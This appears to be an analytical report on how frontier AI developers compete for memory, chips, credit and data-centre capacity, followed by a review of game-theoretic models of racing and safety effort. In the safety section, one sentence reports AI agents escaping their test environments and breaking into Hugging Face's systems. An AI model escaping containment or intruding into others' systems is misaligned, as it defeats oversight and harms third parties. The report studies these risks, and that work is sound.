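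| Third quarter of 2026 | Average DRAM prices are about 4.5 times their level a year earlier |

Memory makers had moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM just as companies were replacing old servers and PCs, and phone sales were stronger than expected. OpenAI's agreements can't have caused this first phase of the shortage, but they may have worsened the next by frightening other buyers. In the same month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver at any price. They might have done so anyway, since SK Hynix had nothing left to sell for 2026.

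Large buyers have run short of memory. Dataconomy (2025) reported that SK Hynix and Micron told Google they couldn't supply more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that Google dismissed senior purchasing managers in South Korea who had failed to secure long-term contracts. But Broadcom's large TPU shipments in 2026 suggest that the refusal didn't stop Google's expansion.

Consumers fared worse. In Tokyo's electronics district, the price of a 32-gigabyte PC memory kit rose from about 17,000 yen in mid-October 2025 to more than 47,000 by early December. Chinese phone makers warned that they might have to raise prices. AI companies were outbidding consumers and phone makers at least as much as they were outbidding each other.

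A year after the agreements, OpenAI apparently still needed memory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met SK's chairman and about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of Samsung's chip business. Samsung called its meeting a seminar on AI in management. Neither company announced a new supply deal.

### Did OpenAI mean to shut others out?

Burch argues that OpenAI may have ordered far more memory than it needs in order to keep it from others. An order of 900,000 wafers a month would give OpenAI 10.8 million a year. Burch estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate cluster would need 3 million circuit boards, each with two Nvidia GPUs, and about 3 million wafers in total, which is less than 30 per cent of a year's supply.

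The arithmetic contains a mistake. Burch also says that each board takes about half a wafer, which makes the total 1.5 million wafers, or 14 per cent of a year's supply, and the apparent surplus even larger. With the same chips, the 30 gigawatts that OpenAI wants by 2030 would need 4.5 million wafers, or five months' supply. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the surplus, but they would need more than twice as much memory per gigawatt for 30 gigawatts to use up a year's output.

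This surplus is weak evidence of a plan to exclude anyone, because cornering a market means buying supplies and keeping them from others, and OpenAI hadn't agreed to buy the wafers. The motive Burch suggests also differs from the one in Salop and Scheffman's theory. OpenAI would be trying to stop people from running AI models on their own phones and laptops, and any harm to Anthropic or Google would be incidental. Burch offers this as a hypothesis and says the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was preparing for future needs.

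One way to test whether a developer intends to deprive competitors is to ask whether its order would make sense if it had no effect on them. Large early orders usually would, because developers often have to buy capacity before they know the demand for it, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out.

Shortages also give developers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three developers each need 100 units of memory and a supplier has 200. If it divides them in proportion to orders, each developer gets 67. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 86 and the other two get 57 each, so it takes memory from its rivals even if it is only trying to meet its own needs. The others will probably start inflating their orders too, so some of the demand for SK Hynix's HBM, which is twice its supply, may be exaggerated. Deposits discourage this because each extra unit ordered costs money.

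Ordinary purchasing explains OpenAI's Korean agreements better than an effort to exclude rivals does. Stronger evidence of exclusion would be a developer buying memory or generators, leaving them unused and refusing to resell them. SpaceX, by contrast, leased its spare chips to Anthropic.

### How much compute is left to bid for?

A developer that can't get new chips can try to rent existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. The total was probably still less than half with the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

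These estimates are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The frontier developers' share is larger with the longer delay.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that a developer can find capacity quickly if it pays enough. Some other chips would be much harder to get. Meta is unlikely to give up the chips that support its advertising business, and many cloud customers have multi-year contracts.

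Leading developers could run out of room to expand quite soon. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing at these rates. Their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 per cent after about two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. If all five leading developers grew this fast from a combined share of 45 per cent, they would need all of the world's AI compute by late 2028. They would face higher prices and unwilling sellers well before then.

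From then on, frontier developers as a group could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and any developer that grew faster would have to take capacity from the others. For the whole group to grow fourfold each year, companies would have to more than double their annual spending on AI infrastructure every year, even with cheaper computation. That spending could already be about $1 trillion in 2027. An order that only inconveniences a rival today could therefore do much more damage in 2028.

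### Who can borrow the money?

Developers also compete for credit. A young company with fast-growing revenue but little history of steady profit is a risky borrower, and a data centre may depend on ten years of rent. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

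About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and puts Anthropic's payments towards the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover some of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Its guarantee applies to $30 billion of the debt and is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

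The interest rates show how much lenders value that protection. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent, while another $4.5 billion with no guarantee pays 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. That overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, since the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack rents them from their owners, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 per cent interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

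OpenAI has looked for similar help. 董 reports in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦* that in June 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to lease a planned 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, which would cost at least $500 billion to complete, and that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee. Critics call such deals circular because a chip maker takes on risk to help a customer buy its chips. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could both lose sales and have to pay its customers' rent.

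Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and two investment firms hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. But one success during a boom doesn't show that lenders would do the same once revenue had fallen. The big cloud companies also have less cash to spare than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

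Guarantees can help developers avoid being shut out. Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI, but it helps Anthropic borrow because it profits from selling TPUs. A new developer without such a backer would have to pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all. The support also gives Google some protection if Anthropic's expansion fails. At Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults, and could end up with the capacity itself.

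## How do rivals respond to a larger cluster?

A developer whose rival is building a larger cluster can order one of its own, rent chips that are already running, get more out of the compute it has, or stop trying to have the most capable model and compete on something else, such as price. OpenAI took over a site in Texas, Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and several Chinese developers have combined efficient training with low prices. These responses take very different amounts of time. The first building at OpenAI's Abilene site was running 16 months after land clearing began, while Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1 within a month of signing.

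It is harder to tell whether a rival's cluster caused any of these decisions, because a developer with fast-growing sales needs more chips whatever its competitors do.

### Did Colossus alarm OpenAI?

Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information that the speed of xAI's construction had caused "anxiety and confusion" among leaders at OpenAI and other rivals. Employees of a competing data-centre company flew over the Memphis building in a propeller plane to photograph it. They noted the gas turbines and looked for clues about how xAI was cooling the servers.

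In October 2024, just after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, The Information reported what the company's leaders were telling staff and shareholders. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*, Sam Altman worried that Microsoft would not deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI. He asked Microsoft to speed up its Wisconsin site, and OpenAI began negotiating with Oracle to lease the whole Abilene site. Bisnow's *OpenAI Says Microsoft Can’t Keep Up With Its Data Center Plans*, which draws on the same report, gives the rivalry with xAI as one reason for the urgency.

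All of this comes from one outlet's unnamed sources, so the later articles don't confirm the first. The account is specific and plausible, but OpenAI was short of compute well before Colossus existed. Business Standard's *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* reported that OpenAI had already spent a year trying to renegotiate its Microsoft contract to get more computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, became less willing to invest after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Bisnow adds that Microsoft feared investors would punish it for spending that wouldn't bring in revenue soon.

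The order of events also limits what Colossus can explain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI discuss a $100 billion cluster for about 2030 |
| April 2024 | xAI starts work on Colossus |
| June 2024 | OpenAI signs for part of Abilene |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus has 100,000 chips running |
| October 2024 | The Information reports Altman's concern and the talks about the rest of Abilene |
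| December 2024 | xAI's million-chip plan becomes public |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate |

OpenAI signed its first Abilene agreement three months before Colossus started up, but xAI still affected the deal. Siegler, in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, quotes The Information's account that Musk had been planning the Abilene site with Oracle and the builder Crusoe. When he decided to build his own data centre instead, OpenAI took his place. This gave OpenAI a site that was already in preparation, which probably helped it more than alarm about Colossus could have.

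Colossus may have influenced how much of Abilene OpenAI wanted. The June agreement covered hundreds of megawatts, but by October OpenAI was seeking the entire site, with about a gigawatt expected in 2026. It eventually got all eight buildings. But OpenAI had larger ambitions anyway, and in September 2024 it was promoting 5-gigawatt data centres, which would cost around $100 billion each according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2024).

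Altman's request to Microsoft doesn't seem to have worked. Part of the Wisconsin site was supposed to open in the second half of 2025, but the first building didn't start operating until April 2026. Microsoft also planned to give OpenAI access to about 300,000 GB200s in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025. That October, Atlanta had roughly half that number and Wisconsin had none.

Stargate looks more like a reply to xAI, because it was announced about seven weeks after the million-chip plan, but The Information had reported on a $100 billion cluster called Stargate the previous April (Fortune, 2025). A later article in The Information, by Aaron Holmes, Gardizy and Amir Efrati, connects the January announcement with a threat from Musk, but the threat was his legal challenge to OpenAI and his closeness to Donald Trump. Standing next to the president at the announcement helped Altman with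 that problem, and his other problem was the shortage of Microsoft servers.

### Anthropic's contracts and rentals

Anthropic has signed a long series of agreements to use other companies' hardware.

| Date | Partner | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | More TPU capacity |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion for data centres in the United States |
| Before May 2026 | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud |
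| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of them by the end of 2026 |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts within a month |
| 22 July 2026 | AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027 |

The April and AMD agreements add up to as much as 12 gigawatts, but less than a gigawatt of that was due in 2026. SpaceX offered far less capacity but could deliver it almost immediately. A new supplier may also have to serve earlier customers first. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI and Oracle were both ahead of Anthropic in the queue for AMD's new systems.

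A developer can rent from a competitor only if the competitor has chips to spare. Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Bloomberg found another reason, summarised in AI Brief's *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 after latency problems* (2026). xAI had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other two campuses in the area, because the sites were more than 10 miles apart, the hardware varied and the network was ageing. These problems matter little for inference, so Colossus 1 was still useful to Anthropic. The deal went ahead even though Musk had publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic" three months earlier, according to Axios.

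A competitor that rents out chips can take them back. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, worked out that the first SpaceX agreement could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Much of the capacity meant to replace Colossus will not have arrived by then.

Anthropic has also looked for much smaller sites. CNBC reported on 18 September 2026 that it was seeking data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, while OpenAI was looking in the Nordic countries. 李 relays the report in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”* and adds that there were also talks in the United States. Anthropic would need 10 to 15 sites of this size to equal Colossus 1, and 33 to 50 to reach a gigawatt.

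Small sites are attractive because developers can start using them quickly. Jabez Tan of the research firm Structure Research says it is often more practical to take a few megawatts at a site that already has power than to wait for a large block in one place. Small sites suit inference but are of little use for a large training run. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) describes them as a stopgap while the gigawatt projects are under construction. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres in the longer term, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

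### Was Anthropic responding to rivals or to customers?

Customer demand explains the 2026 rush better than rivals' clusters do. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but Amodei reported an 80-fold annual rate for the first quarter. At the planned rate, annualised revenue would have risen from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March, but it reached $30 billion. If usage rose in line with revenue, demand was nearly twice what Anthropic had planned for.

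The shortage was obvious to users. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic had strictly limited use of its models and moved towards charging by usage. When it expanded its Amazon agreement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that consumer growth had made its service slower and less reliable at busy times.

Anthropic's use of the new chips is stronger evidence than its statements about them. On the day it announced the SpaceX lease, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, on most paid plans, removed a peak-time restriction, and raised the limits for developers who build on its Opus models (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). A company trying to match a rival's training cluster would have kept more of the capacity for research.

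Anthropic's finances also suggest that it was not buying compute mainly to keep up with other companies' clusters. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, those costs were 55 per cent of revenue, or about $9 billion out of $16.3 billion. If Anthropic had been buying mainly to keep up, its spending would more likely have stayed above its revenue.

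The surge in demand in early 2026 can't explain all of Anthropic's compute deals. Anthropic signed the Google and Fluidstack agreements in autumn 2025, before the surge, and its commitment to Amazon lasts ten years. AMD's announcement quotes Anthropic's Tom Brown as saying that compute was central both to "keeping Claude at the frontier" and to meeting demand. The two motives are hard to separate over several years, because customers will leave if another company's model is better. Anthropic's announcements don't mention a rival's cluster as a reason for buying, but a company preparing to sell shares would naturally prefer to talk about its customers.

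Two developers can also place large orders at the same time without reacting to each other. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes OpenAI's plan for a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia alongside Anthropic's AMD deal. Greg Brockman had just said that OpenAI had to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train" because it had too little compute. Both companies were short of chips, so both would have ordered more even without knowing the other's plans.

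### Getting more from less compute

Some developers can't buy or rent enough compute to match their larger rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such companies can make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. An efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one, because if both become three times as efficient, the ratio between them stays the same.

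Rivals can try to catch up by inventing better algorithms. Having little compute gives smaller developers a reason to try, and they can take risks that would be very expensive in a giant training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, invented a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions save more compute at larger scale, which favours the companies with the biggest clusters.

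Companies with more compute can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It therefore expects any difference in the pace of new algorithms to favor companies with more compute.

Copying an AI system takes fewer resources than inventing it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that o1 took ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

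But copying takes time. Suppose a developer understands a rival's new method on the day the model comes out and needs three months for its own training run. If the rival's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, that compute will nearly double in the meantime. Larger developers can also copy smaller ones, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the work.

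The most promising approach is to train on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the replies as training data. Epoch AI studied smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, distillation reduced the pre-training compute required for a given score several-fold. On MATH, a mathematics test, it reduced that compute by a factor of a hundred or more.

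The difference between the two tests shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests.

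A distilled model also loses more ability the smaller it is. The table gives some of Epoch AI's figures for R1 and its imitators.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small model keeps most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Distillation is also limited because leading developers can restrict access to their best models, and because learning to reason in many settings seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning that a rival must do itself.

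Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation makes a developer three times as efficient, a tenfold disadvantage falls to 3.3-fold, and the time needed to catch up drops from 11 months to between five and six, which is close to the average lag of Chinese models in 2026.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be plenty to improve a model, since researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion.

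On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

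The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's evidence fits either view, since a several-fold gain from distillation could be the largest single factor and still leave much of the work to the developer's own researchers.

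If distillation does work this well, it reduces the value of a larger cluster. The leader pays for the experiments and the training run, then sells access to a model that helps its rivals catch up. It can protect itself by keeping the model private, but then it loses the revenue that would pay for the next cluster.

### Competing on price and openness

A developer can also sell a model that is good enough for most tasks and much cheaper. Epoch AI notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. The ranking exaggerates their popularity, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Still, it shows that some customers choose models that aren't the most capable.

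Releasing a model's weights is another way to attract users without having the best model. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as one reason. Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving the other way, towards closed releases.

SpaceX has responded differently, by renting out its chips. It hasn't given up on Grok, but the leases bring in most of its AI revenue. A developer that has a large cluster but falls behind can therefore earn money by leasing chips to the rivals ahead of it, while one with few chips has to compete on price or openness.

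### What would show that an announcement mattered?

Three kinds of evidence would show that an announcement changed a rival's timetable: dated internal documents, unusually large orders soon afterwards, and model releases that the rival moved to an earlier date. Each would have to show a change from what the rival was already planning.

Internal documents would be the most convincing evidence of how rivals respond to a larger cluster. GeekWire has published details of emails from around January 2018 in which a Microsoft executive told Nadella that OpenAI's people had been visiting the area around Amazon's headquarters. The emails show who was worried, when, and about which competitor. No comparable documents about Colossus have become public. The closest evidence is The Information's report of Altman's concern, which dealt with a cluster that was already running and a model, Grok 3, that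 Musk had promised within months. The report came out about two months before the million-chip plan did.

OpenAI's negotiations for the rest of the Abilene site are the most likely example of a developer ordering compute in response to a rival. They became public about a month after xAI's Colossus started up, and Altman was reportedly worried about xAI at the time. But OpenAI already needed more compute before then, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the site it would have taken without pressure from xAI.

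As a rough check, OpenAI's total capacity shows no sign of faster growth in response to Colossus. It tripled in 2024, before any order prompted by Colossus could have had much effect, and grew 3.2-fold in 2025. It will grow another 2.6- to 3.2-fold in 2026 if OpenAI reaches the 5 to 6 gigawatts that outsiders forecast for the end of that year. Growth might have slowed without pressure from xAI, since tripling requires larger orders each year, but the figures are not direct evidence that OpenAI responded.

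There appears to be no documented case of a developer releasing a model early because a rival announced a cluster. That would be a strange reaction, since a cluster two years away doesn't threaten this month's sales. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies, but that claim is about competition in general, not about cluster announcements.

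The evidence is clearer for Baidu, which changed an established policy and said it was influenced by DeepSeek, which had released a model that Baidu's customers could use immediately. For Colossus, the evidence suggests that a working cluster made OpenAI more impatient and may have led it to take more of Abilene. There is almost no evidence that the announcement of a tenfold expansion changed anyone's schedule.

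## Does competition over compute reduce the effort spent on safety?

A developer that sees a rival building a cluster may need two years to build its own, but it can release its next model weeks sooner by testing it less. Safety work includes testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring models while they run, and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. All of this takes chips, staff and time that could go into making the model more capable.

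### The 2013 racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety teams choose when they race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

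A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that capability usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose *e* = 1, µ = 2, and there are two teams, one with a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability. The scores are then 0.8 and 0.6, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

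If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. The stronger team can then raise its safety level only to 0.4 before it loses its lead, so the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win, and public information would cut the risk from 20 per cent to zero.

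The table applies the model's formulas to four cases, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about their rivals or themselves. Learning about rivals usually increases the risk, except in the last row. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be safer not knowing.

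Under this model, even a truthful announcement of a cluster could be dangerous, because rivals learn something from it about the developer's capability. The leading developers' best AI systems are only months apart, so better information would mostly show them how close they are, and the model predicts the least caution in that situation. But a cluster is only one input to an AI system, and rivals can learn little about a developer's current capability from its plan for a cluster. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and share the market.

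### Close rivals, distant rivals and bluffs

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. The team with the higher score no longer always wins:

chance that team 1 wins = exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

Here *k* is a team's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is zero, both teams are equally likely to win. When *m* is extremely large, the model becomes the 2013 model. If two teams are level and one cuts its safety by a tenth of the maximum, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 per cent at *m* = 6, but only to about 52 per cent at *m* = 1.

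Public information has two opposite effects. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but put less effort into safety when they learn they are close. In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, the first effect is stronger and public information makes the race safer.

Frontier AI currently looks more like a race with a low *m*. Most leads have lasted a few months, customers switch between companies, and Anthropic went from five months behind to first place in about half a year. Accurate information about rivals' compute should therefore mostly reduce risk. That could change if the first developer to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close.

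Inaccurate information can also speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production in 1957, hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that states will act on rumours that an adversary is close to an AI breakthrough. Musk's premature claim that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt could have led a rival that believed it to build faster, but satellite images exposed the exaggeration almost immediately.

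The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, shows the danger of accurate information about a close rival. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but sped it up after the launch and put a satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when the losing team's precautions also affect the risk, because each team then relies partly on the other's caution. This is closer to frontier AI, where an AI system can do damage before its developer has won the race. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks and once broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

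A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a stronger argument for openness. In its model, two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Under some conditions, the leader does best to stop until either safety research or its rival catches up. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

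In the model, firms slow down only if racing carries a high risk of disaster. Suppose profits grow 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. In the simplest version of the model, slowing capabilities to the pace of safety research earns the firms more than racing only if the risk of disaster from racing is at least 10 per cent a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a developer that also cared about harm to other people would slow down at a lower risk.

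### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

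The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations, so they may behave differently from individuals in a short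 game.

### Gan's model of three competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how three equal labs divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research is fixed at 5 per cent of compute, and the labs choose how to divide the rest. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

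| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The difference comes from how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a lab will accept it. Gan measures safety by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of danger over the whole takeoff. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. For a racing lab, the required cut in cumulative hazard is:

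*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest (7.5 per cent), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). The first term is 0.0075, three times the discount rate, because each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest adds 0.075. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, a cut of 0.083 lowers it by only about 2 percentage points.

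Removing the contest alone eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But this figure exaggerates the contest's role, because the contest and labs' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other. If labs first had to count all that danger, removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the difference. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent.

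Several of these numbers are assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose a value of κ that produced that share. The 75 per cent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is set at 25 per cent instead, the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest accounts for less than half of that difference on average. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of very bad outcomes are 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

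The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during takeoff, so moving chips between customers and research costs a lab nothing directly. A real developer needs that revenue to pay for its next cluster.

Because Gan's model fixes the safety share, it can't show whether competition would reduce it. In the model, competition does harm by leaving less time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same argument without a numerical model: racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. It adds that fierce competition would draw people and AI labour away from safety, an effect that Gan's model excludes.

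When Gan raised every lab's safety share to 25 per cent of compute, the risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent. It would have fallen further, but the labs responded by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, which left none for customers.

The value of larger clusters depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with calendar time and the share of compute devoted to safety, but not with total compute. Under this assumption, safety research goes no faster even though each lab's compute grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff. If the extra compute did speed it up, larger clusters would look less dangerous and delay would be worth less.

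### Shorter tests and late safety reports

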